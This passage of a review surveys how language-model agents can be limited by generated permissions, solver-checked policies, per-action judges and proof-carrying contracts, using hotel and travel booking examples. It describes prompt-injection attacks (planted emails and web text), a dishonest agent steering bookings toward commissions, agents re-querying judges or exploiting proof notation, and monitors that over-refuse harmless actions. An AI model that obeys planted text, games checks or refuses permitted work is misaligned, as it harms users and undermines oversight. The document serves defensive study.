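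A bigger problem is that PAuth doesn't detect ambiguity. The model writes one program, the software derives one set of rules from it, and the service enforces them. The headphones request doesn't specify what to do about other items in the cart. A person might have stopped to ask, but the model used the cart's total, and the rule doesn't show that there were other options. Any method for clarifying requests depends on first detecting that a request is unclear.

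The comparison with contracts also has limits. The parties to a house purchase all sign the same text, and a court can settle what it means. With PAuth, each service interprets the task separately. If the shop's model interprets "under $150" as excluding delivery and the bank's interprets it as including delivery, the agent may be able to put the headphones in the cart but not pay for them.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that an agent should work out helpful steps for itself but "should not invent new authority", and that the two are hard to separate because many useful tasks require the agent to interpret an unclear request. In PAuth, the services' models interpret the request instead of the agent. Planted text has less influence on those models, but their interpretation still determines what the agent is authorized to do.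 Ambiguity therefore makes it harder to decide which operations the user has authorized, even though it is separate from the problem of enforcing a rule.

### The Lisbon request as a rule

A hotel booking service's model might turn the Lisbon request into the following rule, written here in a loose form:

```
let flight = the user's flight booking
let hotel = the cheapest hotel in Lisbon with at least three stars
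assert flight.price + hotel.price < 1200
book(hotel, arrival date, departure date)
```

The price limit works very well. If the airline signs a record that the flight cost €310, the hotel service can permit any room under €890. This enforces a total across two companies without a shared register of the user's spending, which an SPKI tag could not do. The rest of the request is harder:

| Words in the request | What the rule needs | Does the request supply it? |
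|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon" | A city | Yes |
| "under €1,200" | A limit on the total | Yes, once the airline has signed the price of the flight |
| "trip" | A list of costs to include | Partly, since it doesn't settle whether the conference fee counts |
| "conference" | Arrival and departure dates | No, though a calendar service could sign them if the user has entered the event |
| "somewhere" | One particular hotel | No, because many hotels would do |
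| "decent" | A test that a hotel passes or fails | No |

If the dates are only on the conference website, they have the same problem as the rent in the landlord's notice. Sharma and colleagues expect only the more sensitive websites to adopt PAuth, so the organizers probably wouldn't sign them.

No one can look up a value for "somewhere" or "decent". The Citi example had exactly one correct payment, and PAuth's rules suit tasks of that kind. Many bookings would satisfy the Lisbon user, but the rule above allows only one hotel, so the model had to choose it using criteria the user never gave: three stars and the lowest price.

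Suppose the cheapest three-star hotel is the damp one at €700, and the pleasant guesthouse at €780 has no star rating. Either choice keeps the total below €1,200. If the agent picks the damp hotel, the booking matches the rule and goes through without a question. If the agent reads the reviews and picks the guesthouse, which the user would like, the service stops the booking and asks the user about it.

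The model could instead leave the choice of hotel open and check only the city and the total. The agent could then book the guesthouse without interrupting the user, but it could also book the damp room or any other Lisbon hotel under €890. The user would have about as much control as with a certificate.

The hotel service also has an interest in the answer. Under PAuth, every service involved sees the full text of the task and any values from other services that it needs to check a call. The hotel service would therefore know that the user's limit is €1,200 and that the flight cost €310, so it could work out that the user might pay almost €890 for a room. As with an SPKI tag, the service would also decide which hotels count as decent.

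Rewriting the request in the way that helped the 29 tasks would remove these problems. PAuth could enforce "book the guesthouse from 12 to 15 May for €780" exactly. But to write that sentence, someone would first have to find the conference dates, search for hotels, read the reviews and choose one, which is what the user wanted the agent to do.

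## Can a language model write or judge the permissions?

PAuth has each service's language model turn the user's task into rules. Other systems place one model between the user and the agent's tools. In some, the model writes rules for the task, which ordinary software then enforces. In others, it chooses which of a service's existing scopes the task needs, or decides, just before each action runs, whether the action fits the request.

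### Writing the rules from the request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a Google prototype that writes a new policy for every task. Before the agent starts, a model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and any background information the developer trusts. In the prototype, that information included the date, email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, what patterns its arguments must match, and why. Ordinary code then checks every call against those patterns.

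In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The model forbids deleting emails. It allows sending them only from Alice, to an address at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. This rule is both too strict and too loose. If a colleague sends an email with the subject "Server down", the agent can't reply under the same subject. But it can email anyone at the company, including people who never wrote to Alice, as long as it puts "urgent" in the subject.

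Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 invented tasks. The agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca, 14.0 without a policy, and 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. They also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one that told the agent to do what urgent emails asked. The results are encouraging, but they don't measure what share of the rules were too loose or too strict.

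Zhu and Wang's intent certificates rely on less background, because the classifier receives only the user's authenticated message and some trusted details about it. It sorts the request into classes such as "read", "create" or "export" and extracts any limits. Fixed code hides the tools that the certificate doesn't cover, then checks the arguments of each call. If the classifier recorded the amount, a request to create an entry for 23.50 doesn't permit one for 2,350.

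Some requests depend on a later choice, such as "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". The system first issues a certificate for reading, and issues a second one for deletion only after the user has picked a record. If the classifier has low confidence, the system asks for clarification.

With hostile or ambiguous tasks, the system accepted drafts that exceeded the request in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. Stricter limits removed these drafts but also removed useful ones.

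### Changing the rules during the task

A policy written at the start can't cover what the agent has yet to discover. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, therefore lets the model revise the policy after a tool call. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

1. The model sees the request and the available tools, and allows only a search for that email.
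2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and posting messages.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes a rule that allows sending email.

From step 2 onwards, the model reads text that an attacker could have written. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver checks whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

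*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If *P* allows every call that *P*′ allows, the change only narrows the policy and takes effect at once. If *P*′ allows even one call that *P* forbids, the change needs approval. Steps 2 and 4 need approval, but step 3 does not.

When GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues assessed wrong refusals by the share of tasks the agent completed, which stayed close to the unprotected agent's share.

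These results mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote rules, not how much the solver helped. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the software approve every expansion automatically, so the solver's check blocked nothing. On AgentDojo, the first policy without any updates reduced successful attacks to 2.5%.

Narrowing can also do harm. Suppose the Lisbon agent may book any hotel in the city for under €890, and it reads a web page with the planted text "conference guests must stay at Hotel Z". This text may lead the model to narrow the rule to Hotel Z. The new policy is a subset of the old one, so Progent applies it without requiring approval, and the agent can now book only the attacker's hotel. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attacker from steering the agent among options that the task allows.

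### Rules that refer to data the model has not seen

A model can write a rule that depends on what the agent finds without reading those findings itself. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include both of Conseca's designers, have the model write rules about sequences of calls after seeing only the request and the tools' documentation. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the model can require the agent to list the transactions first, then pay only a sender and an amount from that list. Planted text might change the data, but it can't change the rule because the model doesn't see that text.

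If the user asks the agent to do the tasks listed on a web page, the policy contains a gap, which the model fills after the agent fetches the page. In this case, the model does read outside text. Tiffany and colleagues reason that the user has chosen to let that page specify the tasks.

Sapien's test was also harsher than Progent's. It assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether any sequence of permitted calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, against 32% for the list. The Toolathlon attacks use tools that the task needs, so a list of permitted tools is little help.

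Agents with Sapien completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. Without any attack, the policies blocked 54 calls in 388 runs. These calls occurred in 20 of the runs, 11 of which failed. One rule required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Another check blocked a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's software had stored it as a one-time payment.

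Other rules were too loose. One specified which payment the agent could edit but not who would receive the money. The test included recent models such as Claude Opus 5, so these mistakes aren't limited to older ones. Still, loose rules accounted for only 2% of successful attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. More than 80% of successful attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning that an exact rule can't capture, such as whether a message was a faithful summary.

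### Choosing from existing scopes

A model can decide which permissions on an existing list suit the task, instead of writing new rules. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) puts such a model in the authorization server. A trusted proxy sends the server the user's original text, so the agent can't alter it. When the agent requests a scope, the server gives the model this text and the name and description of the tool that the scope unlocks, and the model judges whether the tool suits the task. The server then issues a token with only the approved scopes. Choosing from a list prevents the model from inventing a scope, but also from limiting an amount or a recipient.

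To test this, they built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 real tool servers. GPT-4o received one, two or three tools and wrote tasks that would need them without naming them. The researchers then mixed requests for the right tools with requests for wrong ones, most of them from the same server. GPT-4o also acted as the judge. The last column below follows from the accuracy, precision and recall that they report:

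| Tools the task needs | Right tools refused | Wrong tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | About 7% |
| Two | 18% | About 10% |
| Three | 43% | About 13% |

A task can fail if the model refuses any one of its tools, so errors accumulate. The share of tasks with a wrong refusal reached 78% when tasks had three tools.

On a second dataset, Toucan, the model refused only 14% of the right tools for three-tool tasks. El Helou and colleagues explain that Toucan's tasks often list the actions one by one, whereas ASTRA's leave the reader to infer them. The Lisbon request is more like ASTRA's tasks because it doesn't mention searching, comparing or paying.

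*CAPMAS* (2026) replaces the language model with a small text encoder trained to match requests to tool descriptions. On ASTRA and another dataset, the encoder picked exactly the right set of permissions about 91% of the time, choosing from as many as 3,176 tools. It was built for organizations that know their full list of permissions in advance.

ASTRA's answer key counts a tool as correct for a task if GPT-4o was told to write the task around that tool. This is a weakness because a real user might have been just as happy with a different tool.

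### Judging each action

A model that judges each action can consider details that nobody foresaw. In *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, a model compares the arguments of a pending call with the authorized scope. If the model fails to answer, the software records the result as "uncertain" and doesn't treat it as permission.

Using a model as a judge is risky because it often has to read text an attacker may have written. Sapien limits this risk by asking the judge narrow questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a file, and showing it only those two texts. A fooled judge still can't permit a call that the fixed rules forbid. Tiffany and colleagues assumed in their tests that attackers fooled every such judge.

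The judge in Patil's system missed most of the carefully reworded attacks. The system also overrules the judge when it finds that a subtask contradicts the user's request but the subtask's description contains ordinary workflow words and no suspicious ones. The subtask then passes this check. This avoids some needless refusals, but an attacker who knows the words can write a description that passes.

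Judges can also make many mistakes in both directions. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GuardAgent, which it describes as a policy that exists only in a model's prompt. On OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks, GuardAgent allowed 135 of 303 forbidden actions and blocked 42 of 56 harmless ones.

### Translating the request for a solver

Zhang and colleagues' own system, FAVA, uses a model only to extract information. The model reads the task, any standing instructions and the record of what the agent has done. It writes down the goal, the data involved, the actions, any conditions and the destinations, along with the passage that supports each entry. Fixed code turns this into a graph that shows how data could move between sources, tools and destinations. A label such as "secret" spreads along the graph unless an approved step removes it. An SMT solver then checks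 rules such as

for every step *v*, not (*v* holds secret data and *v* sends to the network)

The graph can also record order, so a rule can forbid an agent from committing code before the tests have passed. Zhang and colleagues examined instruction files for coding agents in public software projects and found rules about order in 90% of the projects.

Across 801 test cases, FAVA wrongly allowed only 7 of 638 forbidden actions but blocked 69 of 163 harmless ones. The results vary a lot by benchmark, and a monitor that simply refuses everything makes a useful comparison:

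| Benchmark | Forbidden actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Correct decisions by FAVA | Correct decisions if everything is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench (coding) | 5 of 201 | 15 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 2 of 303 | 54 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 0 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded actions | 0 of 114 | 0 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

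FAVA did no better on the first two benchmarks than a system that refuses everything. Its perfect score on the recorded actions is also less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark supplied the evidence of each violation and FAVA's software attached it to the offending step.

The needless refusals come mainly from the model's record of the task, not from the solver. FAVA blocks the action if that record marks the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous, even when the solver finds no violation. The model also mislabels content. In one case, the agent had to format an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and the model recorded the quotation as new harmful content.

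### Is the model writing its own limits?

Agents need limits because language models misread requests and follow text planted by attackers, so it is somewhat circular to have a language model write those limits. The same planted text might fool both the agent and the model that writes its limits. If both models misread the request in the same way, the limits will permit the agent's mistake.

One reply is to use a separate model. In the main tests of Progent and all the tests of Sapien, the same kind of model did both jobs, but in separate calls with different inputs. Separating the calls gives some protection against planted text, but little against shared misunderstandings. If the model wrongly interprets "decent" as three stars in both calls, the agent will pick a three-star hotel and the rule will allow it.

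The separation is weaker when an agent sets limits for its own helpers. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a main agent to set these limits more precisely. In its case study of a disputed land boundary, the trained agent gave each helper access only to the tools and folders it needed. But a main agent that has read planted text could still give its helpers bad limits.

Giving the model that writes the rules only trusted input is a better defence. In Sapien's AgentDojo tests, which assumed a completely hijacked agent, its policies still ruled out more than nine in ten attacks. But a model without access to the data has to predict what it looks like, and a wrong prediction led to a refusal over "London Luxury Hotel".

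A hijacked agent can also look for gaps in the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that such an agent could predict Conseca's policy and combine steps that each look harmless. Sapien's rules about sequences partly address this. Trusted input isn't always safe either. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address is long enough to hide an instruction.

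A fixed grammar lets software reject malformed rules and lets a solver compare well-formed ones. Neither check will detect a well-formed rule that names the wrong person. In one Sapien policy, the model misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument without a limit. Tiffany and colleagues say comparing policies with the tools' documentation would catch this kind of mistake.

The remaining option is to have a person review the permissions. When a person checked Progent's first policy and every proposed expansion of it, no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so the extra work was modest. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) likewise proposes translating people's written limits into structured permissions that those people can inspect.

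Reviewers have to read the rules themselves, though, not just the explanations. According to Conseca's explanation in the example with Alice, the recipient must be on the list of work contacts, but the pattern accepts any address at the company. Someone who read only the explanation would approve a broader rule than they realized. How carefully ordinary users check what they approve is a separate problem.

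### What the solver cannot check

Suppose the user wrote a Lisbon budget of €1,200, but the model misreads it and writes a limit of €12,000. Progent's solver can guarantee that no later policy exceeds €12,000 without approval, but it can't detect the original mistake. If the model had written €120 instead, correcting the limit would count as an expansion and need approval.

FAVA's guarantee has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues state that it applies only once the evidence is in the graph, so it doesn't cover anything the model failed to extract. In one case, the model missed a project's rules about testing, and the solver approved an action those rules forbade.

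Zhu and Wang's proof that an agent stays within the user's request likewise has to assume an accurate certificate.

None of these tests measured accuracy against answers from the people whose wishes the rules were supposed to express. Zhu and Wang wrote their own reference descriptions, GPT-4o wrote ASTRA's tasks, and Progent and Sapien used benchmarks with invented users. Tsai and Bagdasarian say that a thorough evaluation of Conseca would need data from real use.

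A more direct test would be to show users some bookings that a generated rule permits and some that it blocks, then count how often they disagree with the rule's decisions. Even then, a single set of correct answers might not be enough, since two people who type the same request can want different hotels.

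## Can an agent prove that each action keeps to an agreed contract?

The monitors described so far enforce rules about which tool calls to allow. Whoever writes these rules, whether a person or a model, has to work out in advance which calls could do harm. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) suggests writing down conditions that must stay true instead, such as "total spending is at most €2,000". In this system, called PC2, the agent can propose any call as long as it attaches a proof that the call will keep these conditions true.

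As in proof-carrying authorization, the agent finds the proof and the other side only checks it, but a PC2 proof covers what the call could do rather than which credentials support it. An agent with a valid grant to book hotels must still prove that this booking, at this price, cannot exceed the budget however the hotel responds.

### A family's travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family wants a three-night trip and a visa. The family's agent hires a second agent, which a travel agency built and runs, so the family can't inspect it. The two sides sign this contract:

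| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Budget | Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed €2,000 |
| Hotels | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Passport | It goes only to the designated consulate |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for nights 1, 2 and 3, and a granted visa |
| Payment | The agency receives €300 from escrow once its agent proves the goal |
| Otherwise | The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

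The first three rows are clauses, which must hold at every moment. If *x* is the record of the task, they are

*x*.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ *x*.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀(*h*, *n*, *m*) ∈ *x*.booked: *x*.rating(*h*) ≥ 7

Here "discl" is the set of passport recipients, and (*h*, *n*, *m*) is a booking at hotel *h* for night *n* in the amount *m*.

The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed environment that also acts as the reference monitor. The Airlock holds the passport and the €300, and the agent can act on the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. Anyone can host an Airlock, because both sides can verify which software it runs before they sign. The same contract without the escrow could bind the family's own assistant.

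### What the proof has to cover

Formally, a contract has six parts, ⟨Σ, *C*, View, *T*, ctrl, stop⟩:

- Σ is the set of possible states of the records, such as bookings, ratings, messages and the time.
- *C* determines which states comply with the clauses.
- View(*s*) is the part of state *s* that the agent can see. For the family, this is everything except the passport's contents.
- *T* is the set of tools that the agent may call.
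- ctrl is a tool that only the Airlock can use. It starts the contract and keeps it compliant between the agent's calls, for example by ending it before the deadline.
- stop(*s*) determines whether the contract is inactive in state *s*, either because it has not started or because it has ended.

Each tool comes with a model of its possible effects. In this model, *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that if the agent calls the tool with input *i* in state *s*, the records may be in state *s*′ at some moment during the call. The call includes the wait for the hotel's reply, and *s*′ may reflect changes that the call doesn't cause, such as new mail. The model may include states that never occur, but it must include every state that can.

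When the agent sees the view *v* and proposes the input *i*, it has to prove the following statement, called the obligation. For every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*):

1. there is at least one *s*′ with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), and
2. every *s*′ with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) satisfies *C*(*s*′).

The words "every active state" matter when the agent can't see everything. Suppose that, under the contract, the agent could see only that it had spent between €1,000 and €1,200. A proof for a €900 room would have to hold for a total of €1,200, and it would fail. The agent could not book the room even if the true total was €1,050 and the booking would have kept to the contract.

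The records can also change while the agent is working on its proof. So the agent states how many uses of ctrl the proof should stay valid for, and the proof has to cover every change that could happen in that time. A larger number gives the agent longer to find a proof but makes the statement harder to prove.

The Airlock generates the obligation itself and never accepts the agent's version. Otherwise, an agent could redefine the notation so that the obligation meant "true", and then submit a valid proof of it. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which agents exploited changes to notation in this way.

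### One accepted call and two rejected ones

The paper shows part of a session with a dishonest agent. At the start, it has booked nothing and the visa is pending. These are three of its calls:

| Call | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for night 1 at €260 | Belvedere pays the agency a commission but has no recorded rating | Rejected |
| Book Hotel Aurora for night 1 at €900 | Aurora has a recorded rating of 8 | Accepted, and the total is now €900 |
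| Send the passport to x@visa.io | An email claiming to be from the visa office asked for this | Rejected |

The proof for Hotel Aurora is short. With a simple model of the booking tool, it goes like this:

1. Before the call, spending is €0, Aurora's rating is 8 and nobody has received the passport.
2. During the call, spending is either still €0 or has risen to €900, and the records either contain the new booking or don't. Nothing else that the clauses mention can change.
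3. Both amounts are at most €2,000, the rating is at least 7, and the set of passport recipients is still empty. The clauses therefore hold in every state that the model allows.
4. The model allows at least one state, so the first condition holds too.

In the other two cases, the statement to prove is false, so no valid proof exists. The Airlock doesn't need to detect that the agency wants a commission or that the email is a prompt injection. The agent also can't copy the passport's contents into a message, because the Airlock never gives the agent access to them.

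### Why a call needs a possible outcome

Without the obligation's first condition, the agency could collect its €300 immediately. The tool that releases the escrow, "settle", works only when the goal holds. PC2 expresses this by giving the tool a model that allows no outcomes in any other state.

Suppose the agent calls "settle" while the visa is pending. The model allows no *s*′, so the statement "every *s*′ that the model allows satisfies *C*" is automatically true. If the agent had to prove only this, it would succeed, and the Airlock would run the payment routine. The routine is ordinary software and would release the money, because only the model forbids the call.

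With the first condition, the agent also has to prove that the model allows some outcome. It can do so only if all three nights have bookings and the consulate has granted the visa. In the session, the Airlock rejects an early claim and accepts a later one, without asking the family to approve the payment. The agency therefore gets paid only for finished work, and the family can't withhold that payment.

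### Does a proof add anything to an ordinary check?

Ciliberto and colleagues compare PC2 with policy engines, which decide by a fixed rule. A rule that caps each of the three nights at €600 keeps the total below €2,000. But it rejects one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which total €1,900. PC2 allows these bookings because each one keeps the total within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that no safe rule that relies on the same view and models can be more permissive than the obligation. A safe rule never allows a call that might break a clause, so every call it allows meets the obligation.

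The €600 rule is a weak baseline, though, because a monitor that keeps a running total would also allow the three bookings. An ordinary program could check everything in the family's contract by adding up prices, comparing a rating with 7 and looking up a recipient. Proofs become necessary when no program can decide in every case whether a call is safe, and the travel contract has no such conditions. The Airlock's more modest advantage over a running total is that the family only has to state the budget, and the Airlock derives from the tool models what each call has to satisfy.

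### An expert whose verdict counts as true

Some clauses need a judgement that no formula can make. For these, the two sides agree on an "expert" when they sign, meaning a fixed procedure whose verdict counts as true. The family's expert is a specific model, given a specific prompt, that rates hotels from photos and reviews.

The Lisbon user could do the same for "somewhere decent to stay". "Decent" would then mean that a specified model, given a specified prompt and evidence, scored the hotel at least 7. Unlike with an SPKI tag or PAuth, the booking service would not decide what counts as decent. Both sides would agree on the judge in advance, and neither could replace it when they disliked an answer.

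The agent also can't repeat a question until it gets a favorable answer. If the expert gives Hotel Belvedere a 5, the Airlock returns that recorded 5 when the agent asks again. Without the record, asking again could produce a different score, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If each independent attempt had a 10% chance of producing a 7, ten attempts would produce at least one 7 with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

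However, the clause now depends on the rating rather than the quality of the room. The expert may give an 8 to a damp hotel with flattering photos or a description written to impress a language model, and a 6 to a lovely guesthouse with four reviews. Booking the damp hotel would then comply with the contract even if the guests dislike the room.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing an expert on borderline and misleading examples before signing, specifying which evidence it receives, and stating when new evidence justifies another rating. The choice of evidence is particularly important because the recorded rating applies only to the same hotel with the same evidence, so an agent that could choose the photos could try a new selection after every low rating. The paper doesn't test any of these precautions.

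### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it ends, whatever the agent does. The proof follows the contract one operation at a time:

1. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses.
2. When it runs a call, it has checked a proof of the obligation, which covers the state that the records are actually in.
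3. The tool's model includes every state that the call can lead to, so all of these states satisfy the clauses.
4. Between calls, ctrl keeps the clauses true.
5. Each operation therefore starts and ends in a compliant state, and so does the next.

None of these steps depends on how the agent chose the call or found the proof, so the theorem also covers agents that are malicious or have followed planted text. It does depend on the Airlock, the tools and the contract. Extending the guarantee from the records to the outside world takes seven assumptions in all:

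| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | The models include every state that a call can lead to | A retry records a booking twice, and the model allows for only one |
| Control | The Airlock starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls | It begins to close the contract too late to meet the deadline |
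| Execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes the price after the check |
| Fidelity | The records correctly describe the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records still show as held |
| Adequacy | Compliant records mean that the people have the protection they specified | The contract limits recorded bookings but leaves out a hotel's extra charges |
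| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has the card number and pays a hotel directly |

Isolation doesn't automatically keep information private. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees.

Keeping within a budget "at every moment" requires more than checking it before each call. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs computing jobs that cost money until they stop. Suppose the budget is €100, the jobs cost up to €2 a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. If a monitor begins to stop the jobs only when the bill reaches €100, the final bill may be €110. PC2's clause for this case is *b* + *rh* ≤ *B*, where *b* is the bill, *r* the rate, *h* the time needed to stop and *B* the budget. The Airlock therefore has to begin stopping the jobs before the bill exceeds €90. By contrast,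 *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes ending an agent's work when it violates a budget, and distinguishes stopping later calls from preventing an overrun during a call.

The deadline guarantees only that the contract will begin to settle or terminate by that date, so the family may still have no rooms. Schneider's result implies that no monitor can force an agent to finish its work. The escrow at least gives the agency a reason to finish, which the family's own assistant would not have.

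### Keeping the records true

The fidelity assumption requires the most work outside the logic. For payments, the paper uses a ledger and a payment provider that can issue instructions with a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. The Airlock writes the limit in the ledger before it asks for the card. For each payment *j*, this maintains

amount charged*ⱼ* ≤ limit issued*ⱼ* ≤ amount recorded*ⱼ*

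Adding up all the payments shows that total charges never exceed the recorded total, and the clause keeps that total within the budget. If the Airlock waited for a receipt before recording a payment, a hotel could charge money that was not yet in the ledger.

The ledger would prevent the overspending in the SPKI example of three €500 bookings, because each attempt would count toward the total, whether or not a confirmation arrived. But the ledger never removes or lowers an entry. If the hotel turns down a €900 booking after the Airlock has recorded it, that €900 remains unavailable for the rest of the contract, although the hotel never charged it.

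The provider also has to enforce the limits, fees included, and the Airlock can't force it to. Similarly, a signature can prove that the booking service sent a hotel confirmation, but not that the hotel will hold the room. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore suggest recording who is responsible for each such condition, and they discuss deposits and insurance for cases where one fails.

### Clauses that allow a useless trip

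Adequacy is the assumption closest to what the user wants. Let *w* be the state of the world, and let *ρ*(*w*, *s*) mean that the records *s* describe it correctly. Adequacy requires

*ρ*(*w*, *s*) ∧ *C*(*s*) ⟹ Safe(*w*)

where Safe is a formal statement of the protection that the two sides want. For the budget, Safe states that total charges are at most €2,000, and the ledger's inequalities prove the implication. But people choose Safe as well, and no proof can establish that they chose the right condition.

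In the paper's own counterexample, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could prove that every call satisfied the clauses and still produce a trip that nobody could take. For Lisbon, it might book a flight on 12 May and a hotel from 19 May. The paper cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield and, like them, accepts that every contract has gaps.

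The family's contract also has gaps, at least in the short form that the paper prints. Its clauses and goal don't specify a city, so three nights in three cities would satisfy them. They also don't require the agent to get the visa before it books, or to book rooms that the family can cancel. In the session, the agent commits €900 to Hotel Aurora while the visa is still pending. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets its €300 escrow back but may have to pay up to €2,000 for rooms it can't use.

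The contract also gives the agency no reason to save money. The Airlock rejected Belvedere because it had no rating, not because of the commission. Among hotels rated 7 or higher, the agent can choose the one that pays the agency most, at any price within the budget.

### Can another agent find the missing clause?

As one remedy, Ciliberto and colleagues propose a "formalizer agent" that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but that nobody wants. It might show the family a trip with mismatched dates and ask whether it would be acceptable. They also suggest reusing contract templates that people have already reviewed. A template for trips could require the dates to match, so each family would not have to think of that requirement.

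They haven't built or tested a formalizer, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to translate a formal statement back into English without access to the original request. A second model then compares the translation with the request. Hiding the request matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" may translate the formal statement as a description of sorting even when it isn't one.

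For statements in Lean, the language that PC2 uses, this method detected 88% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged about 13% of the correct ones. Its average accuracy on the two groups was 88%, compared with 80% for a single model that saw both texts and 83% for that model when it also had a list of what to look for. The Lean statements came from mathematics competitions, and most of the faults were mechanical changes, such as negating a statement or changing a number.

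A missing clause is harder to find this way. If the family asked for "a flight and a hotel" and the contract requires a flight and a hotel, the two texts agree, even though neither gives dates. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a different check, in which a model writes the specification separately in two formal languages and a solver must prove the two versions equivalent. This can catch a slip in one version, but not an omission that both share, such as the missing dates.

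Showing people concrete outcomes seems more promising. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. It describes TiCoder, a programming tool that asks users about cases where its candidate programs give different results. If someone wants the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

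But TiCoder needs candidates that disagree. If every draft of the travel contract leaves out the dates, comparing the drafts won't produce a question about them. A formalizer would need some idea of what makes a trip useless, which it could probably get from a language model's general knowledge. This should work for mismatched dates, since almost everyone wants them to match. It would help less with whether this family minds changing hotels every night, which the family can only answer if the formalizer asks.

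Experts can miss gaps in a specification too. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test found the problem. Where no complete check for such errors exists, *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends using a model's draft only to start a review and having a person decide whether to adopt it.

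### Checked in Lean, untested in use

The definitions and proofs behind PC2 are available in Lean, so a computer can check that the theorems follow from their assumptions. This check doesn't cover whether a hotel keeps its promises or whether the family wanted a different trip.

Nobody has yet reported how well agents work under such contracts. The proofs in the travel session are only sketches. Ciliberto and colleagues say an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether they finish useful work at a reasonable cost. They want it to count completed tasks as well as violations, so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything.

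Finding the proofs is probably the smallest of these problems, at least for contracts about budgets and bookings. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Showing that €900 is within a €2,000 budget is trivial by comparison. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the gaps in the travel contract support their argument.

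PC2 also covers only one agent under one contract so far. If the travel agency's agent hired another agent to find the hotels, the two would need a subcontract that preserved the family's clauses. Such subcontracts are left for a second paper.

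## What do a signed instruction and a user's approval establish?

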